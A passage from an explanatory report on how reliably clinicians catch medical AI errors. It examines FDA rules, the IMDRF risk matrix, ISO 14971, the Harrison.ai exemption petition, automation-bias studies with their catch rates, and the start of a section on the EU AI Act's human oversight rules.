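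That could be difficult under the detection and diagnosis rule, which requires the test images to represent the typical patient population and allows extra cases only to make sure that "important cohorts" are large enough. FDA's examples of cohorts do not include device errors. Too many errors in one study could also teach the readers to distrust the device, so that they catch a larger share of its errors than they would in a clinic. The cleanest solution seems to be a separate test, with a small number of errors mixed in among correct outputs.

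### What a test with 15 users can show

Human factors validation tests whether people can use a device safely. Representative users carry out the important tasks in a realistic setting while observers record mistakes, near misses and confusion. FDA usually expects at least 15 people from each group of users, such as nurses or radiologists.

Of the four rules in the table, only the one for retinal software mentions human factors validation. It requires a test of how the training program affects users' performance, and that program teaches people to take good photographs of the eye. The test therefore measures whether a clinic assistant can supply a usable image, not whether anyone would notice a wrong diagnosis.

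Even a test aimed at wrong outputs would be weak evidence for a high catch rate if it had only 15 participants. Suppose each user sees one wrong output and all 15 reject it. If the true chance of failure is p, and the users fail or succeed independently, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^15. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^15 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

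The true failure rate could therefore be about 18% even if every user in the test succeeds. Reviewers might then catch only 82% of the AI's errors, which would reduce risk by a factor of about 5.5 if they never changed a correct output to a wrong one. Supporting a factor of 10 with the same confidence would require 29 users with no failures, and showing that the failure rate is below 1% would require 299.

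The test is normally used to find design faults, such as a misplaced button, and watching 15 people is a good way to do that. But a fault that affects one user in ten would still have about a 21% chance of affecting none of the 15, and the test cannot establish precisely how often people detect AI errors.

FDA's more general advice on such evidence has been changing. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. 24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Devices* describes recommendations on design, risk management, bias and monitoring over the product's whole life. FDA sought comments on these before finalising them. Like other FDA guidance, the document would not bind developers even when final, whereas the special controls in the four regulations are legal requirements.

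### The international risk matrix

A widely cited convention outside the US regulations gives direct credit for a human decision-maker. It is a risk matrix for medical software, published in 2014 by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. FDA used the framework in its 2019 draft guidance on decision-support software but later dropped it. As FDA presents the matrix, category IV has the greatest impact on patients and category I the least.

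| What the software does | Patient in critical condition | Patient in serious condition | Patient in non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

Software that informs a clinician about a critical or serious condition is two categories below software that diagnoses or treats it. For a non-serious condition, the difference is one category. The matrix does not account for how often clinicians notice the software's mistakes. If clinicians almost always followed software meant only to inform them, it would have nearly the same practical effect as diagnostic software but would stay in the lower category.

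The difference makes sense because software that contributes one fact among many usually has less influence than software that settles the diagnosis, however many of its errors the clinician catches. A regulator also has to sort products before anyone has used them. But a developer can describe a product's role modestly in its intended use, and a busy clinic may rely on the product more than the description implies.

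The January 2025 follow-up leaves the matrix in place. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the 2014 document and covers more products, including software that forms part of a physical device. It offers no new way of assigning categories, but it describes human involvement more precisely, with four degrees of autonomy:

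- Non-autonomous: a user considers the output when making a decision.
- Supervised: the output takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can intervene.
- Conditionally autonomous: some outputs take effect without a user and others go to one.
- Autonomous: the output affects care without user intervention.

Only non-autonomous software fits the definition of human review used here. A supervisor who has to interrupt the software may act too late. With conditional autonomy, the effect of review depends on which outputs go to a person. IMDRF gives the example of software that filters out normal findings and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. If that software classifies an image of a cancer as normal, the clinician never sees it, so review catches none of the cancers the software misses. US triage software avoids this because it must leave every image in the queue.

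FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI also treats supervision as lowering risk. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers with FDA submissions, reports that FDA's paper places action under a clinician's supervision below fully autonomous action on one of its two scales. FDA's paper also suggests, according to the article, that software for patients may rate higher on the other scale because patients cannot check the output, which implies that clinicians can.

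The discussion paper covers testing, and one of its proposed benchmarks includes automation bias. It lists five ways to confirm performance in clinical settings: retrospective evaluation on real patient inputs, "shadow" use with the outputs hidden from those providing care, standardised encounters with actors, clinicians' judgments of real cases, and prospective studies. Shadow use can measure how often the software makes errors but not how often the reviewer catches them, because the treating clinician doesn't see the output. A prospective study could measure both, but only if the researchers established the right answer for each case and recorded what the clinician changed.

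### The order of risk controls

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, takes a more cautious approach to relying on users. It treats risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and it ranks the ways of reducing it:

1. Make the design inherently safe.
2. Add protective measures to the device or its manufacture.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

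A developer of software that reads eye photographs might first design the camera so that blurred images are rare, then make the software reject any that still occur. An instruction in the manual to check for blur comes last, because it works only if staff read it, remember it and act on it.

An instruction to "review all outputs" also belongs in that last group. A developer can strengthen it by building review into the design, for example by hiding the output until the radiologist has recorded an independent opinion. That might prevent some of the six cancers that the unaided readers found in the constructed example from being missed, although the radiologist could still change a correct opinion after seeing the output. ISO 14971 assigns no standard percentage reduction to any of these measures, so a developer needs other evidence to claim one.

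The standard and the risk matrix serve different purposes, but they are in some tension. A developer using the matrix can place software up to two categories lower because a clinician makes the decision, yet telling that clinician to be careful is the last resort under the standard for controlling the remaining risk.

### The dispute over exempting radiology AI

The argument about whether radiologists can be relied on to notice faults intensified in October 2025, when Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology AI, petitioned FDA to exempt four types of software from the 510(k) requirement: image analyzers, triage software, combined detection and diagnosis software, and software that assesses lesions for signs of cancer. A company that had already obtained one clearance for the same or a related type would be able to launch further products without a new 510(k), provided it monitored them after sale,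 trained users and continued to meet the special controls.

One factor FDA considers for such exemptions comes close to explicitly crediting human detection. The factor is met if changes that could affect safety will be "readily detectable by users by visual examination" or by routine testing before they cause harm. It is also met if the changes are unlikely to increase the risk materially. According to the petition, radiologists would readily detect such changes by looking at the images or through routine testing.

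FDA rejected that claim when it denied the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, FDA reasoned that the patient's true condition may not be known before a wrong output has contributed to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. A radiologist who disagrees with the software knows that one of them is wrong, but the image may not show which. FDA is much more sceptical here about what a clinician can detect than it is when it exempts decision-support software.

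Part of the case for the petition is about access. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, by Harrison.ai, cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. Some tools abroad check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the petition's complaint that manufacturers often cut their products down to a few narrow tasks for the US market. Reader studies covering 100 findings would be slow and expensive, but if these tools find disease earlier, keeping them out also harms patients.

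Opponents doubted that one clearance proves a company can be trusted with the next product. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, said existing review "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The Radiological Society of North America accepted that the petition identified real problems but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful. FDA reported that, over several years, it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code, for reasons that included problems with performance tests or results. Many of these submissions came from companies that already had a clearance for similar software.

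Harrison.ai interprets the same statistic as a sign that the evidence requirements are unsuitable. The statistic alone can't show whether that is right, because many holds could result either from FDA asking for too much or from companies testing too little. But it weakens the petition's central idea, that a first clearance shows a company has learned how to produce the evidence FDA expects.

The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 practitioners, took a middle position. Its members worried that the exemption would leave hospitals to check devices without being paid for it, and that small practices could not do that work. If FDA granted the petition anyway, the College wanted manufacturers to take part in an independent national registry of device performance. It also suggested that if FDA restricted the software to people qualified to interpret images without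 it, reader studies might matter less and FDA could judge the software mainly on its standalone accuracy.

Harrison.ai made a similar proposal after the denial, endorsing a public comment that called for standalone studies in place of reader studies. It argued that clinicians "routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations". This would use human review as a reason to stop measuring its effect. In the constructed example, the readers find six of the ten difficult cancers when they work alone, but miss four of those six after seeing the device's output. The readers could all be fully qualified, and neither their qualifications nor a standalone test would predict that loss.

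The proposal is stronger when the alternative is no product at all. A large standalone study can cover rare findings and many hospitals, whereas a reader study is limited by how many hours radiologists can spare. A reasonable compromise might be to use standalone tests for most findings and a smaller reader study that concentrates on the device's errors. That would cost less than a full reader study for every finding and would give FDA more information about the catch rate than current studies are required to provide.

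In its denial, FDA pointed manufacturers to predetermined change control plans, in which a company specifies future updates in advance and can make them without another submission. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said the plans do not address its main objection to the evidence FDA demands. In November 2026 the company announced that FDA had granted breakthrough device designation to its software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation can speed up FDA's review but does not allow the company to sell the product. A radiologist using such software would have to check a whole written report, including what it leaves out, rather than a few marks on an image.

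## What clinicians catch when medical AI is wrong

FDA does not ask developers how often clinicians catch an AI system's errors, but researchers have tested this by showing clinicians AI output that the researchers knew was wrong and counting how often the clinicians still reached the right answer. The clinicians caught from about one in seven errors to nine in ten, depending on their experience, the kind of error and how the AI presented its answer.

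### The early experiments

In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

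The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study in which inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 19.8% of mammograms when the suggested category was wrong, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and 45.5% for very experienced ones. When the suggestion was right, all three groups chose correctly about 80% of the time. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the study can't show how many of the 12 with wrong suggestions they would have misclassified anyway.

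*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians who are shown AI predictions. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each diagnosed nine short written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

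In this study, a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not restore the lost accuracy, though they could in principle expose a bad model by showing that it relied on something irrelevant.

### The catch rate and the fall in accuracy

The 11.3 points in Jabbour and colleagues' study are the drop in clinicians' accuracy compared with working without AI. Many papers report only this kind of drop, which can't be converted into a catch rate without knowing how often the clinicians were right on the same cases unaided.

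*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested how wrong AI results affect radiologists' decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session, and in the other three they saw results that supposedly came from AI, 12 of them deliberately wrong: four lung cancers labelled normal and eight healthy patients labelled abnormal. The analysis left out one radiologist who had not fully believed the cover story.

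Without AI, the other five radiologists asked for a scan in about 97% of readings of the four cancers. When the AI called those cancers normal, they asked for a scan in 67% of readings (95% confidence interval about 53% to 79%), a fall of 30 points. They correctly sent the eight healthy patients home in 49% of readings without AI and in 14% after a false alarm (about 5% to 33%), a fall of 35 points. The two falls are similar, but the radiologists caught two thirds of the false reassurances and only one in seven of the false alarms. Both catch rates are imprecise.

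The false alarms were hard to catch partly because those X-rays already looked suspicious. Even without AI, the radiologists wanted a scan for them about half the time. Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older study of mammography software by Alberdi and colleagues. Unaided readers in that study found 46% of the cancers that the software missed, while readers who used the software found 21%. This 25-point drop is smaller than the one in Bernstein's study, but the mammography readers caught a much smaller share of the missed cancers than Bernstein's radiologists did.

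To decide how much risk reduction to credit to human review, a regulator needs to know what share of wrong AI outputs clinicians catch. The fall in clinicians' accuracy when the AI is wrong measures how much worse they do than they would have done alone.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to critically evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. Half the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

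Physicians who saw only error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who saw some wrong advice. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). This understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the second group were right. The trial's published summary does not include a catch rate, so any figure for the cases with planted errors is an estimate. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with correct advice, it was right on roughly 54% of the cases with planted errors using the adjusted difference, or 62% using the raw difference.

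*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a program the researchers built to search dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answer questions and cite its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's choice and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that choice, and kept or changed their own answer. Some of CORA's answers were wrong. The researchers had not planted these errors, and the physicians did not know about them in advance.

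The published counts imply the following breakdown.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The physicians' catch rate was therefore 34% (roughly 25% to 44%, ignoring that each physician made several of the decisions). Chanda and colleagues emphasise a higher number, reporting that physicians resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%), but this covers only the 48 decisions in which the physician started with the right answer. In the other 44, the physician and the program were both wrong at first, and no physician ended up right. A regulator who took 64.6% as the catch rate would be using nearly double the rate across all 92 decisions.

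CORA alone was wrong on 12.5% of these decisions, and the physicians who had seen its answers were wrong on 17.4%. The physicians missed 61 of CORA's errors and gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, a wrong override rate of about 10%. The risk reduction factor was 0.72, so the review added errors, even though the physicians did much better with CORA than without it.

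Shared errors also appear in a more lifelike setting. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only about half of the consultations, chosen at random. The researchers could therefore count how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestions.

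When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who could not. Much of the agreement therefore came from cases that were hard for both physicians and the AI, rather than from deference. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Physicians who saw the wrong suggestion caught the error at most about 44% of the time, because some who rejected it will have chosen another wrong diagnosis. With the AI, the share of consultations in which the physician listed the right diagnosis among up to three rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

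### Known errors in radiology

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of something very close to human review as a regulator might imagine it. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In this study, the first reader was either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists, and it marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read the same images with the marks visible and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. Biopsies or two years of follow-up showed that 85 of the 220 women had cancer and the rest did not.

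The second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). They also raised 55 false alarms in 998 breasts that the first reader had correctly cleared, and dismissed 13 of 316 correctly marked cancers. These counts combine first reads by AI and by people. They are best treated as approximate because the accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper imply fewer first-reader errors than its table of outcomes shows.

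The AI alone was 74.0% accurate, and review raised accuracy to 80.8%, a risk reduction factor of about 1.35. This is one of the few experiments in which review clearly reduced the AI's errors, partly because the AI was mediocre at the chosen setting and raised many false alarms for the readers to correct. The readers did best on benign calcium deposits, dismissing 63% of the false alarms over larger deposits and 46% over smaller ones, but only 21% over benign masses.

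The readers were tougher on AI than on their colleagues. For first reads of equal quality, the odds that the second reader's final decision was right were about twice as high when the first read came from AI. Automation bias would have the opposite effect. But the readers' toughness also had a downside, since the AI had marked all 13 of the dismissed cancers. One of the researchers works for the AI system's maker, and the study took place at a single hospital.

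Experience made a large difference in two other studies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked harmless features of the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. The rate dropped from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

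In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate was deliberately wrong, residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 45.3% of cases. Residents in their fourth or fifth year did so in 89.3%, almost as often as they did when the estimate was right.

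That is the highest catch rate in any of these experiments, but it may not hold in a clinic. The wrong estimates were conspicuous because they differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points. The residents also read a description of what the scan showed. A wrong AI mark on a real image is harder to check because the radiologist has to interpret the image as well.

### Why screening programmes that use AI can still do well

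Trials in real screening programmes are much more encouraging. The largest randomised one is Sweden's MASAI trial, whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. About 53,000 women had AI-supported screening, and about as many had standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each examination for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

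The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. AI-supported screening also found a significantly larger share of cancers than the control group's 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier analyses of the same trial, summarised in Kohli's *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (2026), found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and gave radiologists 44% less reading work.

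Some reports overstated the evidence. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the difference in interval cancers as an established reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 women screened with AI support and 93 screened without it, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, which is still impressive given how many human readings the system removed.

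*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) describes Germany's PRAIM study, which was larger but not randomised. It covered 463,094 women, and radiologists chose whether to use the AI. They detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, and recalled similar shares of women for further tests. The software also checked the radiologists' decisions, and prompted them to look again if they had cleared an image that it rated highly suspicious.

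Both studies compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. Neither reported how often radiologists corrected the AI when it was wrong, and their good results could have occurred even with a low catch rate. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, for example, physicians gained 104 right answers where CORA was right and lost 17 where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose by 12 points, but the share of questions they answered correctly when CORA was wrong fell from 52% to 34%. If physicians kept gaining and losing right answers at the same rates per question, any program that was right more than about 53% of the time would improve their accuracy on average.

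A good AI system in a screening programme is right far more often than that, so even a radiologist who defers to it will usually benefit from it. A trial run while the software was working well can't show what would happen if the software got worse.

However, the screening trials, unlike the laboratory experiments, measured the results of the whole procedure in actual patients. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed would usually appear later as an interval cancer, and Gommers and colleagues counted those. A health service could reasonably adopt the MASAI procedure on this evidence without knowing the catch rate, but it should not then credit the radiologist with catching the AI's errors in another procedure or with another AI.

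Radiologists can also override the AI when it is right. Sossavi and colleagues describe a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Screening found about as many cancers as before, but 38% more cases went to a discussion between radiologists. They also cite evidence that radiologists in such discussions give an AI's warning less weight than a radiologist's. In a real programme, they will therefore dismiss some cancers that the AI had found.

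### When the AI is better than its reviewer

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were less accurate than the program they were checking, and this is becoming common. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians gained almost nothing from access to a more accurate program, probably because they often didn't follow its suggestions.

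Later trials found larger gains but the same pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in a 2025 trial did better on patient-care tasks with GPT-4 but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians working with AI outperformed those using conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

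The gap in diagnostic accuracy between AI and physicians became much wider in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI doctors debate a case, ask questions and order tests one at a time. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

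If a system is wrong 17% of the time and a reviewer corrects 20% of its errors, the review does more harm than good once the reviewer wrongly overturns more than about 4% of the system's correct diagnoses. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study overturned about 10%. A physician who simply replaced the system's diagnosis with their own would make things far worse.

But the study compared the AI with physicians who worked without it, so none of them saw its diagnosis and decided whether to accept it. The 36% might understate the catch rate, since it is often easier to see that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit than to think of a rare disease unprompted. It might also be too high, because the cases the AI got wrong were probably harder than average.

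The reviewers might also be different people. Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, repeats TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams, rather than generalists, normally handle cases this difficult. A simulation can supply only the facts in its case file, whereas a doctor at the bedside may notice that the patient is confused or that the record belongs to someone else. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish effects on patients. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

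### What might help clinicians catch more

Experience in the specialty has the most consistent support as a factor that helps clinicians catch AI errors. It helped in the mammography, aneurysm and resident studies, although none of them could assign experience at random. Even Dratsch's very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. The physicians in Pakistan still lost 18 points after a 20-hour course on AI, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course reduced the loss.

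Explanations have a mixed record. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

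Compared with no AI, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, gains that could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors, but the figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% when they saw a single diagnosis without it. With the list, they adopted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

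So the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a plain answer seems to have other causes. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and the radiologists were more willing to follow it when it was right. GPT-4 gave only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, partly on different cases, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result for the list casts some doubt on FDA's 2022 guidance, which treated a list of options as a protection against automation bias. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five gives doctors the false impression that it includes everything worth considering.

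Citations can do more harm than a bare answer if the doctor misjudges them. When physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The sources can't have proved a wrong answer, but many were about the right disease or drug and looked relevant. This was not a randomised comparison and the numbers are small, but the result is still troubling for FDA's decision-support exemption, which relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation. The study required these physicians to rate every source, and they often abandoned a correct answer after judging that a source supported the wrong one.

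How an image result is displayed matters too. Bernstein and colleagues found that when suspicious areas were marked with a box, radiologists missed 20.7% of cancers after a false "normal", down from 33.0% without boxes. The images falsely called normal had no box, so the researchers suggest that boxes on the other images left radiologists with more attention to spare. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

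Bernstein and colleagues also told radiologists in some sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In those sessions, the radiologists followed 86.0% of the false alarms, compared with 80.5% when they believed the result would be deleted. A radiologist who disagrees with a recorded AI warning and turns out to be wrong has left evidence for a lawsuit. If that explains the difference, a hospital that keeps careful records of AI output may be discouraging the overrides it wants. However, the effect was small, and the participants faced no real legal risk.

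Telling the second reader that the first read came from AI also seemed to help in Sossavi and colleagues' study, where corrections rose from 13.6% to 19.1% with disclosure. These figures are described as shares of cases, so they are not catch rates. The finding has limited use in most clinics, because doctors there already know which results come from AI.

Another proposal is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Oversight is only as strong as the evidence behind it* (Soares, 2026), an article for a company that sells AI review software, reports research in which this reduced over-reliance while explanations alone did not. That makes sense, because a doctor who has already committed to an answer has a reason to notice when the AI disagrees. But it is not sufficient, since all of Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered first and still gave up 17 of their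 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer immediately, so we don't know whether the physicians would have given up more if they hadn't answered first.

Having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion can protect correct answers from bad advice, but it may also make doctors less likely to accept good advice when they are wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early, but hardly at all once the doctors had formed a hypothesis. Recording the first diagnosis still lets a hospital see when a doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestion.

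Even less evidence supports showing clinicians how confident the AI is. Sossavi and colleagues propose confidence scores to keep readers from dismissing cancers, as readers did in their study, but they did not test the scores. A score would help only if it were low when the AI was wrong. Otherwise it could mislead doctors, at least those early in their training, as the wrong risk percentages did in the study of residents.

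### The range of catch rates

The table shows how often clinicians were right when the AI was wrong. Where a study also measured unaided accuracy on the same kind of case, the difference between the last two columns is how much accuracy fell.

| Study and reviewers | Type of error | Right without AI | Right despite the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced, moderately and very experienced radiologists | Wrong mammogram category | Not measured | 20%, 25%, 46% |
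| Bernstein and colleagues: radiologists, no box, result kept on file | Cancer called normal | 97% | 67% |
| The same radiologists | False alarm | 49% | 14% |
| Aneurysm study: inexperienced, moderately and very experienced readers | False alarm | 63%, 60%, 63% | 23%, 47%, 63% |
| Sossavi and colleagues: second readers | False alarm by AI or a person | Not measured | 49% |
| The same second readers | Cancer missed by AI or a person | Not measured | 38% |
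| Trial in Pakistan: AI-trained physicians | Wrong diagnosis | Not measured | About 54% to 62% (inferred) |
| Chanda and colleagues: physicians in dermatology | Wrong answer with citations | 52% | 34% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues: family physicians | Wrong diagnosis | At most 61% | At most 44% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage and advanced residents | Wrong cancer risk | Not measured | 45%, 89% |

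Most of the catch rates lie between 20% and 65%. If reviewers never changed a correct output to a wrong one, a 20% catch rate would reduce the error rate by a factor of 1.25, and a 65% catch rate by a factor of about 2.9. Even the advanced residents' 89% would reduce it by a factor of only about 9. Reviewers do change some correct outputs to wrong ones, so the true factors would be lower. None of these studies would justify a regulator in assuming that a clinician's review removes nine tenths of an AI system's errors.

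Clinicians may catch fewer AI errors in ordinary practice than in laboratory studies. Sossavi and colleagues warn against applying their catch rates to screening programmes because 85 of the 220 women in their study had cancer, which may have made the readers more vigilant. Cancers are rare in real screening, and people tend to miss rare targets more often. The experiments also contained far more AI errors than a good product would make, which may have made participants more alert. Many of the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study took part on days without clinical work, when they were probably less tired than usual.

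The rates may also be too low, because participants worked without some of the protections that doctors normally have. Sossavi and colleagues' readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists saw only one view of each chest. In a clinic, a doctor with doubts can order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again. Some planted errors may be more persuasive than the ones real systems make. Participants also could not hurt a patient, which probably made some of them less careful than they would be at work.

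## The EU AI Act: human oversight required, but no exemption for having it

Adding a human reviewer affects a product's legal status much less under the EU AI Act than under US law. A US developer can take a program out of medical device regulation by letting clinicians review the basis for its advice. In the EU, a company can't take a system out of the "high-risk" class by adding a reviewer, and it must make human oversight possible for any system in that class. The Act's term "human oversight" is broader than human review, since it also covers people who watch a system while it runs and can stop it.

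The Act splits the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a software company sells a program to a benefits office, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

### Why adding a reviewer does not change the class

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

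The initial classification of an AI system under Annex III depends only on what the provider intends the system to do, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May. A program that ranks job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a manager reads the ranking, so the manager's involvement "has no effect" on its class. The Commission adds that a provider cannot keep a system from being classed as high-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

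The lack of an exemption stops providers from claiming lighter treatment based on untested review. It is also rather blunt, because a hiring tool whose users catch nine errors in ten gets the same risk classification as one whose users catch none. A provider can't improve that classification by showing that review works.

The Act does give weight to human review when the Commission considers adding a use to the Annex III list or removing one. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider whether a person can override harmful decisions or recommendations. This assessment applies to a whole category of systems, not to one company's product. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and saw no immediate need to change it.

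### The four exceptions

A provider whose system has an Annex III purpose can still argue that the system is not high-risk because it meets at least one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3). The Commission wants all four read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The examples below come from its draft.

| Exception | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
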